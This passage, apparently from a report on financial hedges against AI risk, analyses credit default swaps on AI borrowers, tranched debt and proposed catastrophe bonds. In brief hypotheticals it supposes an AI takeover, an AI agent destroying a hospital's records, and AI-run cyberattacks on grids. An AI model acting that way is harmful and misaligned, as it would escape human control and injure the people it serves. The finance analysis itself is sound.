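The gap is probably widest for the strongest companies. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) explains that factors other than default risk usually drive spreads on the highest-rated borrowers, because their default risk is remote. Meta's spread, for example, reached 108 basis points in October 2026, which implies a 9% chance of default within five years. S&P had rated Meta AA− in the spring, and historically far fewer than 1% of companies with similar ratings have defaulted within five years. Meta might be riskier than its rating suggests because it still has so much borrowing ahead, but it is unlikely to be ten times riskier.

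For CoreWeave the overstatement may be smaller. People also bet on its bankruptcy on Polymarket, an exchange for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. In late November, Polymarket prices implied a 21% chance of bankruptcy by the end of 2027, while the swaps implied a chance of default above 70%. Most of that gap arises because the swaps cover a longer period. At the 1,314 basis points that CoreWeave's swap reached that day, the formula gives a 21% chance of default over the 13 months to the end of 2027, almost the same as on Polymarket. A company can default without going bankrupt, so the swap figure should be somewhat higher if both markets are right. I would not rely too heavily on the agreement, because people had traded only about $435,000 across three Polymarket contracts, and those traders could look up the swap price.

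### From a niche trade to $9 billion a week

Until the autumn of 2025 there was little reason to insure the debt of the big technology companies, because they paid for most of their investment out of profits. Then they began borrowing to build data centers. A swap market formed for CoreWeave in late September, according to the capital-markets magazine IFR, and one for Nvidia followed in mid-November. Swaps on Meta started trading in October.

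Oracle became the most popular company to buy protection on. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) attributes this to the company's huge spending, its central place in a web of deals between AI companies, and a weaker credit rating than Microsoft's or Alphabet's. The weaker rating appealed to buyers because protection on a company that is very unlikely to default gains little value in a crisis. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI's Borrowing Binge* (2025) reported that by early December 2025 Oracle protection cost more than at any time since the global financial crisis. The price was still only about 1.25% a year, according to Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside*, a third of what it would be twelve months later.

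Spreads rose unevenly. In late July 2026, disappointing news about AI spending sent technology shares sharply lower, but MSCI found that the credit market hardly reacted. MSCI considered default risk "extremely remote" at the largest cloud companies except Oracle. By October the mood had changed. Interest rates were rising, and AI companies had raised an estimated $466 billion of debt so far that year, up from $101 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hedgeweek. Broadcom and SpaceX were reportedly planning new financings that might together exceed $100 billion. Bloomberg attributed the trouble at the time more to the market having too much of AI companies' debt to absorb than to any decline in the borrowers' finances.

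Spreads were highest in late November and early December. CoreWeave's reached 1,314 basis points on November 25, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), another AktienCheck article. Reuters' *Investors see rising risk of SoftBank default* reported that the spread on SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a large stake in OpenAI, reached a four-year high the next day. Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target for the fourth quarter by nearly 20%. On December 4, Oracle's spread rose 21 basis points to a record 385 on Markit's data, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. (The 393 figure comes from another data provider, ICE, and was recorded earlier in the day.) S&P still rated Oracle BBB−, one notch above junk.

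The table gives a recent high for each borrower and the five-year default probability that the formula produces with a 40% recovery.

| Borrower | Spread (basis points) | Date in 2026 | Implied five-year default | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | November 25 | 67% | *KI-Schulden* |
| SoftBank | 535 | November 26 | 36% | Reuters |
| Oracle | 393 | December 4 | 28% | *Oracle Anleihen* |
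| SpaceX | 226 | October | 17% | Hedgeweek |
| Meta | 108 | October | 9% | Hedgeweek |
| Nvidia | 101 | October | 8% | Hedgeweek |
| Alphabet | 94 | November 20 | 8% | *KI-Schulden* |
| Index of investment-grade companies | 62 | October | 5% | KSL |

The price of swaps on Nvidia hit another record in late November, during the best week for share prices since 2022, as AktienCheck noted in *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* ("Shares celebrate, the credit market warns"). Shares and swaps had also moved apart in July, but in the other direction. A swap is therefore an unreliable substitute for a put on a technology index over a few weeks, although the two should move together in a crash.

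Trading has grown faster than prices. Investors traded $4.6 billion of swaps on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in the first quarter of 2026, up from $759 million a year earlier, according to clearing-house data in The Star's *Hyperscaler debt flood fuels derivatives bonanza*. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers.) Morgan Stanley estimated that trading in swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia exceeded $9 billion a week in September, up from an average of less than $2 billion a week in July. The Financial Times reported the estimate, and Hedgeweek summarized it. Trading in all credit default swaps averaged about $16 billion a day in the second quarter, or roughly $80 billion a week, so these seven companies may have accounted for around a tenth of all trading by September.

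### Banks need the protection, and few trades set the price

Much of the demand comes from banks, which don't necessarily expect a default. A bank normally limits how much it can lose on any one company, counting its loans and derivatives together. Hyperscalers have borrowed so much that some banks are getting close to their limits. If a bank at its limit buys $100 million of protection on Meta, it can lend Meta about $100 million more, or arrange Meta's next bond sale and earn the fees. The bank may pay more for the swap than it expects to lose on the loan, because the swap also lets it take on new business.

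A Bloomberg article carried by The Star shows the effect on prices. In May 2026, protection on $10 million of Meta's debt cost $73,000 a year. The same protection on an index of North American investment-grade companies cost $52,000, although the average company in it had a credit rating four notches below Meta's. Matt Mandell, who runs trading in single-company US swaps at Bank of America, said much of the demand came from the desks that manage banks' exposure to their trading partners. Some hedge funds responded by selling protection. Andrew Weinberg of Saba Capital called it "an inefficient market".

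Share investors have since started buying the swaps too. Hedgeweek reports growing interest from fund managers who want to hedge technology shares and find swaps cheaper than put options. When they buy in large numbers, they push up the spread of a company like Nvidia, even though they have learned nothing new about its ability to repay.

There are also few trades to smooth out these effects. Even for large companies, there can be fewer than ten swap trades in a day, according to KSL, so one modest order can move the price. The weekly total of $9 billion is large, but it is spread across seven companies and made up of large trades between professionals. A bank desk with a limit to meet could move a spread by several basis points in an afternoon, and a newspaper might attribute the move to growing fear of an AI crash.

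The prices can still be informative. CoreWeave's spread of around 1,130 basis points in mid-October was a useful warning, since its shares then fell 48% in a little over five weeks (Protos, *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*, 2026). But a rise of 20 basis points at Meta or Alphabet is weak evidence of anything.

### Baskets, and the missing AI labs

An investor who fears a general bust may want protection on several companies at once. In February 2026, JPMorgan began selling a basket of swaps on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Offers Clients a New CDS Basket to Hedge AI Debt Risk* (2026). The basket trades in lots of $25 million, with $5 million of protection on each company. It is easier to find a counterparty for one standard package than for five separate trades in thin markets.

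However, the basket spreads its protection over some very safe companies. If Oracle alone defaulted and its bondholders recovered 40%, the holder of one lot would receive $3 million, which is 12% of the $25 million covered. The other $20 million of protection would pay out only if Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft also failed, and a crash could halve their market value without bringing any of them near a missed payment. Dividing a basket into tranches would let buyers choose how many failures to insure against. The basket also leaves out CoreWeave and SoftBank, whose swaps have the highest spreads.

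OpenAI and Anthropic are also missing from Morgan Stanley's count of the most traded names. A swap needs a borrower with debt that investors can trade. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two labs' bankers were still pressing for the investment-grade ratings that would open up the main corporate bond market. There may be private contracts on either company, but probably no active market. According to Realtid, investors instead trade swaps on the companies that supply the two labs with computing power. For example, the price of protection on Oracle rose in December on news that OpenAI had missed its target.

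Swaps on Oracle are an imperfect proxy for swaps on OpenAI, because OpenAI could fail while Oracle found other tenants for its data centers, or Oracle could default because of its own debts while OpenAI kept operating. A company can also borrow through a separate entity, whose default may not trigger swaps on the company itself. Bloomberg described talks in October about a vehicle that would buy chips with outside investors' money and lease them to Oracle. If that vehicle defaulted, Oracle might owe the vehicle's bondholders nothing extra, in which case there would be no credit event for swaps on Oracle. CoreWeave already had $5.2 billion of debt at the end of September whose lenders have no claim on the company as a whole.

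### Four possible futures

A credit default swap refers to a borrower and its debts, not to AI. It protects someone worried about AI only if the event they fear would stop that borrower from paying its lenders.

The swaps fit best in the first scenario, an AI investment bust. Suppose a lab that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars cannot pay. Oracle's income falls short while its interest bill stays the same. Lenders ask for higher rates on new debt, which makes the old debt harder to refinance. KSL describes how swaps can feed this process, since a higher price for protection can prompt investors to sell the company's bonds and so raise its borrowing costs further. The holder of a swap gains first as the spread rises and then, if there is a default, from the payout.

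Even here, the swaps are an imperfect hedge for anyone who doesn't own the debt. Oracle's shares fell from around $250 to about $99 in the year to late November 2026, even though Oracle had not missed a payment. A shareholder who had hedged with swaps would have made some money as the spread rose, but far less than the shares lost unless the swap position was very large. Swaps can also expire too early. A five-year swap bought in 2026 pays nothing if the company doesn't default until 2032, and struggling companies may survive for years if they can still borrow. In early December, when CoreWeave's unsecured bonds traded at about 79 cents on the dollar, investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for a new $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

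In the second future, AI succeeds quickly and its dangers grow along with it. Revenue grows, borrowers repay their lenders easily, and spreads fall. Suppose someone bought $10 million of five-year protection on Oracle at 393 basis points, and a year later the spread was back at 144. They would have paid $393,000 in premiums, and getting out of the remaining four years would cost nearly $900,000 more, for a total loss of about $1.3 million. The most they could lose over five years is just under $2 million, whereas a short seller's losses have no limit. But they would lose money even if they had correctly predicted that AI would become powerful and dangerous. Expecting AI to be powerful is, by itself, a reason to sell this protection rather than buy it.

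The swap could still pay in this future in two ways. A company that built its data centers for a lab that falls behind could go bankrupt in the middle of a boom. Or the dangers could become visible enough for a government to restrict AI development. A data-center operator with as much debt as CoreWeave ($47.5 billion, according to Thomas) could hardly survive a long shutdown, and its spread would jump as soon as investors thought one was likely. This second possibility resembles Cowen's argument for puts and has the same weakness, since it depends on alarm turning into lost revenue within five years. In both cases, the buyer also has to guess which borrower will be hurt.

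The third future is an AI accident that leaves one company with an enormous legal bill. A swap on that company pays only if the bill stops it from paying its lenders. Refusing to pay a court award would not by itself be a credit event, because the standard corporate contract covers only borrowed money, so buyers would probably have to wait for a bankruptcy. The Californian utility PG&E triggered a credit event when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing possible wildfire claims of more than $30 billion. BP spent roughly $65 billion over several years on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but never defaulted.

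Most AI developers that have swaps look more like BP. Alphabet and Meta both build advanced models, and either could pay a judgment of tens of billions of dollars and still meet its debts. CoreWeave's finances are much weaker, with $4 billion of shareholders' equity against $87.4 billion of liabilities at the end of September, according to Protos. But CoreWeave rents out computers, and a court would more likely blame an accident on whoever built or used the model. Swaps are hardest to find on OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies where a huge liability is easiest to imagine.

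Credit default swaps on an AI company would do little to help the victims of an AI accident. A hospital group whose records an AI agent destroyed might lose $200 million and collect nothing from a swap, either because the AI company could easily afford to compensate everyone and so didn't default, or because it fought the claims in court until after the swap expired. The hospital needs a contract tied to the accident, since a swap on the AI company is better suited to the company's lenders.

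The last future is an AI takeover. If it followed a long boom, the swap would lose value during the boom, as in the second case. Collecting after the takeover would require a committee to meet, dealers to hold an auction and a seller to pay, which would be impossible if humans were extinct. A takeover that left people alive might not trigger the contract. The AI systems would presumably still want working data centers, and the companies that owned them might keep paying interest on their bonds. Someone who buys protection on Oracle because they fear a takeover is insured against a missed bond payment, which might never happen even if a takeover occurred.

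## What would dividing the risk into tranches add?

Someone who buys a default swap on one AI company has to guess which company will fail. Buying protection on five companies avoids that guess, but most of the cost covers single failures, which may not be what the buyer is worried about. Tranches split a pool's losses by size, so one investor can bear the first default or two while another loses money only if defaults become widespread.

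### How a pool becomes tranches

A bank or fund manager gathers a number of loans or bonds into a special purpose vehicle, like the one that issues a catastrophe bond. The vehicle then sells several classes of claim on the pool, which together form a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Each class, or tranche, has a lower limit and an upper limit, stated as shares of the pool. Its investors lose nothing until the pool's losses reach the lower limit, and they have lost everything once losses reach the upper limit. In between,

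share of the tranche lost = (pool loss − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For example, if a pool loses 8% of its value, investors in its 7–10% tranche lose a third of their money.

The equity tranche takes the first losses and pays the highest yield. Its usual buyers are hedge funds and other speculative investors. Arrangers often have to keep some of it, because outsiders suspect they know more about the loans than they admit. The mezzanine tranche takes losses next and attracts funds that want more yield than a top-rated bond pays. The senior tranche loses money only after the others have lost everything, so it can earn a much better credit rating than the underlying loans. The rating matters because many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only highly rated debt, as *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) points out.

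A synthetic CDO does the same thing without owning any bonds. The vehicle sells default swaps on a list of borrowers and collects the premiums, while investors' principal sits in safe collateral. When a borrower defaults, the vehicle pays the swap buyer out of the collateral and writes down the equity tranche first. This works much like a catastrophe bond, except that the trigger is a company's default instead of a hurricane. The arranger doesn't need the borrower's consent or any of its bonds, so the total value of swaps on a company's debt can exceed the debt itself.

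The best-known synthetic tranches are based on the CDX index, a list of 125 North American companies with investment-grade ratings. In the years before the financial crisis, investors could trade slices covering 0–3%, 3–7%, 7–10%, 10–15% and 15–30% of its losses. Each company makes up 0.8% of the index, so a default with a 40% recovery causes a loss of 0.48% of the index. At that recovery rate, the 7–10% tranche begins to lose money at the fifteenth default.

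### Five AI borrowers

Suppose a $100 million pool covers five AI borrowers equally. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting within five years, and bondholders recover 40%, so each default costs the pool $12 million. The 10% is illustrative but of the right order. In August 2026, swap prices implied about 7% on average for the hyperscalers and more than 16% for Oracle, according to The Corner's *Tech giants’ CDSs trigger warnings over AI debt*. Oracle's figure has risen a lot since.

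Suppose the equity tranche takes the first $12 million of losses, the mezzanine tranche the next $12 million, and the senior tranche everything above $24 million. One default then wipes out the equity tranche, a second wipes out the mezzanine tranche, and the senior tranche starts to lose money at the third.

If defaults are independent, the chance that all five borrowers survive is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one default. At the other extreme, the five always default together or not at all. In the middle column of the table, there is a 10% chance of an AI investment bust. Each borrower has a 55% chance of defaulting if the bust happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance of default is still 10%.

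| | Independent | 10% chance of a bust | All default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one default | 41% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of at least two | 8.1% | 10.7% | 10% |
| Chance of at least three | 0.9% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Expected loss, equity ($ million) | 4.91 | 3.62 | 1.20 |
| Expected loss, mezzanine ($ million) | 0.98 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Expected loss, senior ($ million) | 0.11 | 1.09 | 3.60 |
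| **Expected loss, whole pool ($ million)** | **6.00** | **6.00** | **6.00** |

The pool's expected loss is 6% in every column, so correlation only moves losses between tranches. Equity investors do better when defaults cluster, because most of the time nobody defaults. The mezzanine tranche's expected loss hardly changes. The senior tranche's expected loss in the middle column is 10 times that in the left column, and in the right column it is 33 times that in the left.

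This makes the senior tranche the natural choice for someone who fears an industry-wide bust. If sellers believed the defaults were independent and only wanted to break even, they would charge about $108,000 for five years of protection on the senior tranche, which would pay $36 million if all five borrowers failed. Protection on the whole pool would pay $60 million in that case but would cost $6 million, mostly to cover isolated failures.

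But the senior tranche is a bargain only if sellers misjudge the correlation. Sellers who accepted the figures in the middle column would charge at least ten times as much for it, plus extra for the risk of a loss in a year when their other investments were probably falling too. And the buyer would receive nothing if only two of the five companies collapsed.

### How closely AI borrowers are tied together

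Most AI debt depends on a few labs continuing to pay for computing power, and their suppliers have begun to lend to them or guarantee their obligations. Broadcom launched a $60 billion debt financing in the autumn of 2026 to help fund Anthropic's data centers. Nvidia was in talks in July to guarantee as much as $250 billion of OpenAI's leases, according to Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies*. Google has agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent and power bills at a Texas data center in return for a stake of about 20%, according to Realtid's *Bankernas AI-larm*. Steven Kohlenstein, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, told Bloomberg that investors' exposure ultimately goes back to "the same underlying AI investment cycle", even when it is spread across different issuers and sectors.

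Guarantees like Google's probably make small losses rarer and large losses more likely to happen at the same time. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the data center's lenders could turn to Google for payment and might lose nothing. They would lose heavily only if Google were in trouble as well. In a pool of guaranteed loans, some of the risk would therefore move from the equity tranche to the senior one.

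Still, companies whose share prices and swap spreads move together don't necessarily default together. Of the five companies in JPMorgan's basket, only Oracle might default in a bust, and protection on a senior tranche would then pay nothing. Five companies like CoreWeave would be much closer to the right-hand column. Rivalry between the labs also reduces correlation, because a lab's failure could send its customers to a competitor that rents from a different company.

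A pool of AI companies would lack the diversification that protects senior investors in the CDX index. Longstaff and Rajan found that the market priced the index's tranches as if single-company failures cost 0.4% of the index about every 1.2 years, industry-wide failures cost 6% every 41.5 years, and economy-wide failures cost 35% every 763 years. The collapse of one industry would therefore not reach the more senior tranches, which start taking losses at 7%, but the collapse of the AI industry would bring down the whole AI pool.

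### Did investors charge enough for the worst years?

A senior tranche on company debt loses money only when many companies fail at once, which normally means a severe recession. Coval, Jurek and Stafford called such securities "economic catastrophe bonds" and asked whether investors earned enough for holding them. Credit ratings measure how likely a loss is or how large it will be on average, but not whether it comes in an ordinary year or in a depression, when money is hardest to replace.

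Coval and colleagues priced that difference using five-year options on the S&P 500. Options with different fixed prices can be combined into a bet that pays a dollar only if the index ends near a particular level. The price of the bet is what investors will pay for a dollar in that outcome. The researchers then modelled 125 identical companies whose assets move partly with the stock market, and which default if their assets are worth less than their debts after five years. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual spread on the CDX index. Finally, they simulated each tranche's losses at every level of the stock market and priced those losses with the values taken from the options.

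In data from September 2004 to September 2007, the model's spread was more than three times the actual spread for the 7–10% tranche and four times for the 10–15% tranche. The equity tranche, however, paid more than the model required. An investor in a AAA-rated tranche could have earned four to five times as much for similar risk by selling puts on the stock market and buying cheaper puts further out of the money. The senior tranches still looked badly overpriced even when the economists assumed that the market could not fall by more than 60%. They concluded that investors had treated the tranches like ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating.

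If they were right, protection against an economic catastrophe was selling at a large discount just before one arrived. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) disputed this in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options*. They doubted that the hedge funds and investment banks active in both markets would have overlooked such a mispricing, and they attributed the apparent mispricing to how the earlier model handled the timing of defaults. That model matched only the index's five-year spread and let companies default only at the end of the fifth year. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also matched the spreads at shorter maturities, which required letting individual companies fail suddenly for reasons of their own. This moved expected losses from the senior tranches to the equity tranche, and they then found little mispricing before the crisis.

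During the crisis, their model could match senior prices only if it included a small chance of a catastrophic market crash, which they set using the price of the most senior tranche. Seo and Wachter (2018), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, later explained prices both before and during the crisis with a model in which the probability of economic disaster changes over time.

The reply uses more information from the market, so the claim that senior investors earned a quarter of what they should have is probably too strong. But Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also found that ordinary index options provide very little information about the chance of an extreme crash. Several assumptions fitted the option prices almost equally well but gave very different prices for the most senior tranche. Anyone pricing a senior tranche on AI debt would face the same problem with much less data.

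### What went wrong in 2007–08

Mortgages caused the most damage. Arrangers pooled home loans from across the United States, assuming they would not all default at once, and then house prices fell nationwide. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of the default risks and the correlation between them. Modest errors in those estimates were enough to give a AAA security a reasonable chance of default.

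In the five-borrower pool, for example, if each borrower's chance of default is really 20% rather than 10%, and defaults are still independent, the equity tranche's expected loss rises by a factor of 1.6 and the senior tranche's by a factor of seven. Subprime lenders had little default history to check their estimates against, and there is even less for companies that have just begun borrowing to build AI data centers.

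The damage to prices also spread well beyond mortgages, to tranches that had suffered no losses. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues report that the yearly cost of protection on the most senior CDX tranche, which takes losses only above 30% of the index, rose from 5 to 100 basis points. Someone who bought five-year protection on $100 million at 5 basis points would have paid $50,000 a year. If the price had reached 100 two years later, the contract would have saved a new owner about $950,000 a year for the remaining three years, so the original buyer could have sold it for well over $2 million. Cowen's argument calls for this kind of trade, which worked because a liquid market existed before anybody was frightened.

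### Tranches on AI debt in 2026

The largest tranched deal of 2026 financed Nvidia processors that SpaceX leases. A vehicle called the Saturn Funding Trust sold about $32 billion of notes in November to buy them. According to *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), an AktienCheck article, the largest tranche was $25.2 billion of Class A-3 notes paying 8.259%, and $2.6 billion of Class B notes paid 8.759%. Moody's gave the Class A notes a provisional rating of A3 and the Class B notes Baa1, one notch lower, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026).

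These notes are divided into tranches but pool little risk, because one company pays all the rent. SpaceX signed a "hell-or-high-water" lease, under which it owes five years of payments even if the chips break or become obsolete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. If SpaceX stops paying, every class is in trouble at the same time, and the senior holders' advantage is a better claim on whatever the chips sell for. Some lenders therefore tried to bar SpaceX from launching the chips into space for its planned orbital data centers, where nobody could repossess them. It is unclear whether the final documents include the ban.

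The main notes yielded about 8.3%, while SpaceX's ordinary bonds yielded about 7.2% even though they were rated one notch lower, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*. Buyers such as Pimco evidently did not rely on the rating alone, whereas Coval and colleagues believed that senior investors had done so before 2007.

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana has a similar structure. The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reports that the fund manager Blue Owl invested about $3 billion of equity in 2025, beneath $27 billion of bonds. Blue Owl would normally take the first losses, but Meta promised to pay the difference if it left its lease and a sale of the building didn't cover the bonds and Blue Owl's investment plus a modest profit. So the equity is fairly safe while Meta is solvent, but the whole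 structure depends on Meta.

Banks have also looked at significant risk transfers, which are closer to a true tranche. The bank keeps a set of loans on its books and sells notes whose investors lose principal if the loans default, usually starting with the first losses. In May 2026, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank SMBC were exploring such deals for data-center loans, according to Exame's *Grandes bancos buscam repassar risco de dívidas bilionárias* (2026). The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reports that Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considered them riskier than the usual risk transfers, because there are only a handful of operators and construction can fail or run over budget.

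Existing tranches offer little to someone who wants protection against a general AI bust. Dealers trade the JPMorgan basket as a whole, and there does not appear to be a public market in slices of it or of any other AI-only basket. CDX tranches are a poor substitute. Five companies make up 4% of a 125-company index, so if all five hyperscalers defaulted with a 40% recovery, the index would lose 2.4%, and the equity tranche would absorb all of that loss.

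### Krishnan's three tranches

Tranches divide losses by size, whatever the cause, but Krishnan's sketch in Strange Loop Canon divides them by cause. It assigns misuse of AI to the equity tranche, biological risk to the mezzanine and societal collapse to the senior. The order makes some sense, since misuse is probably the most frequent and least costly of the three, and collapse the rarest and worst.

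Suppose a vehicle covers the world's AI-caused losses over three years, with an equity tranche for the first $5 billion, a mezzanine tranche up to $25 billion and a senior tranche up to $100 billion. If criminals use AI agents to shut down a payment network and cause $40 billion of damage, the equity and mezzanine investors lose everything and the senior investors lose $15 billion, even though the whole loss came from misuse. If the equity tranche had been labeled "misuse" and a higher tranche "biological", the "misuse" investors would have to cover all the damage from a $2 billion biological accident.

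One fix is to keep the tranches but stop tying each one to a particular harm. All the harms would then need a common measure, such as insured losses, which an outside firm would have to add up, as AIR did for the Mariah Re tornado bond. Insured losses might describe a cyberattack reasonably well, but they would miss most of the harm from an engineered pandemic, because most deaths and lost output never become property claims. After a societal collapse, there might be no insurers left to report losses. Pooling would also help less than it does for company debt, since a jump in AI capability could make all three harms more likely at the same time.

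The alternative to tranches is a separate contract for each cause, with its own trigger. A hospital group could then buy cover against AI-enabled cyberattacks without paying for pandemic risk, and investors could study one danger at a time. A single vehicle could issue all three contracts and share the legal costs. But the collapse contract would have no junior investors to absorb losses first, which is what makes a senior tranche cheap to insure.

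## What bonds tied to AI have been proposed or issued?

Catastrophe bond investors are already interested in AI, but mainly in insuring its data centers. The broker Aon estimates that one data-center campus can need more than $10 billion of insurance, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026). S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* notes that some large insurers offer a few billion dollars of cover for a single site, but none can insure a whole site alone. Banks that lend for construction want more protection than that, so insurers and brokers have turned to hedge funds and other investors. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports plans for bonds that would each provide up to $1 billion of cover for one data center or a group of them.

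These bonds would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes, though tornadoes are also a concern. Swiss Re estimates that more than 40% of US data-center capacity is in zones with potentially significant tornado risk, and some clusters of data centers fit inside a 20-mile radius, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk*. Catastrophe bond investors know these dangers well but know much less about the contents, which now make up 50–75% of a data center's value. An Nvidia chip typically lasts one to three years under heavy use and loses value quickly, and older chips often sit beside new ones. Insurance Insider ILS reports that one fund manager declined to cover data centers in January 2026 because of doubts about how to model and value the contents. The first bonds will therefore probably use parametric triggers, perhaps with readings from the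 site's own sensors.

Despite the AI label, such a bond's payout would not depend on how AI systems behave. It would pay if a tornado destroyed a hall full of chips, even while the AI industry was thriving, but not if an AI agent brought down a power grid or an undamaged data center had no tenants.

Even these bonds have not yet been issued. In April 2026 Joe Peiser of Aon expected the first within 12 months. In September Swiss Re still described the work as in "prospective stages" (Artemis, *Swiss Re sees $200bn premium in data centres, renewables by 2030*), and Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* lists the bonds as under discussion and design. Willard (2026), in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, reported on December 1 that investors at an industry webinar thought the market could take on the risk but were concerned about price and concentration. Euler ILS Partners, an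 investment firm, has planned a $1 billion sidecar, which gives investors a share of one insurer's premiums and losses, and expects returns above 15%.

### The nearest things to a bond on AI harm

As of early December 2026, no catastrophe bond appears to have been written to cover harm caused by AI, though some cyber bonds might cover it incidentally. In December 2025, the insurer Beazley sponsored a $300 million cyber bond with an indemnity trigger, described in Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*. If AI agents carried out a wave of ransomware attacks, Beazley's losses would probably count toward the trigger, just as losses from human hackers would.

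Investors considered that possibility in April 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment manager Man Group concluded the existing bonds could withstand the turbulence. That should reassure investors, but if Man Group is right, the bonds are a poor hedge against AI-enabled attacks because they would pay out only after a much worse event.

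Cyber bonds would also miss some AI failures. AI can do harm without a break-in, as Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen points out in a study described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. For example, a hospital's own scheduling agent might cancel thousands of operations by mistake. Bonds on cloud outages are narrower still. The third Cumulus Re bond raised $35 million in 2026, 75% more than the second, and Artemis reports that its trigger depends on outages in a cloud provider's main US regions. It would pay out whether an AI system or a power cut caused such an outage.

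Catastrophe bonds can at least cover harm that people cause on purpose. In 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from the first catastrophe bond to include US terrorism risk, according to *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026).

### Reti and Weil's bond for AI developers

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes that the companies that build the most advanced AI models sponsor catastrophe bonds. The bonds would cover losses too large and unfamiliar for ordinary liability insurance, such as those from an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event or an industry-wide total of AI losses, but each of these is hard to define well.

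Unusually, developers with better safety practices would pay less. Each would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of those practices. Nobody publishes such an index yet. Reti and Weil expect an industry consortium or standards body to build it from the work of organizations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to disclose technical risk measures and accept outside audits.

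They guess that investors would lose 2% of their principal in an average year. They add a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 times that loss, which gives a premium of 10% (2% + 8%) to 14% (2% + 12%). They suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each pay about $10 million a year. The resulting $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a 10% premium or $357 million at 14%, which matches their range of $350–500 million.

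The arithmetic is right, but AI Frontiers doesn't define the loss multiple the way the market does. The market divides the whole premium by the expected loss, while AI Frontiers adds its multiple of the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself. A premium of 10–14% is therefore a multiple of 5 to 7 by the market's definition. Reti and Weil cite a historical range of roughly 2 to 5, so their bond's multiple would be at or above the top of that range. The table shows how much the definition matters if the 2% expected loss is correct.

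| How to price a 2% expected loss | Yearly premium | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers' formula | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| A multiple of 4 to 6, as the market defines it | 8–12% | $417–625 million |
| The average multiple for new bonds in mid-2026 (2.29) | 4.6% | about $1.1 billion |

It is also unclear whether the developers would share the money. If each had its own bond, $10 million a year would buy each developer only $71–100 million of cover, which is close to the smallest size that justifies a catastrophe bond's legal and modelling costs. If all five shared one bond, a single accident could use up all the cover. If each developer had an independent 2% yearly chance of an accident that bad, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Investors would want a premium based on 9.6% rather than 2%.

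All these amounts are small compared with the losses the bonds are meant to cover. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was not a catastrophe, is three times the largest amount of cover in the plan. That largest amount, $500 million, would pay for 0.5% of the $100 billion of direct damage in the disaster that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think that legal requirements and growing investor confidence could raise it to $3–5 billion within years. At their rates, that much cover would cost the industry $300–700 million a year in premiums. Large developers could afford this, but the cover would still be at most 5% of a $100 billion loss.

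They also note that their bond would probably lose money when AI shares were falling, and they suggest that investors could pair the bond with a bet against technology stocks. The combination has the same weakness as Cowen's short position. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of the bonds at a 12% premium and sells $40 million of technology shares short. If the shares rise by 30% in a year, the $12 million loss on the short position uses up the whole premium. Puts would limit that loss, but their cost would also come out of the premium.

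### A bond whose issuer writes the trigger

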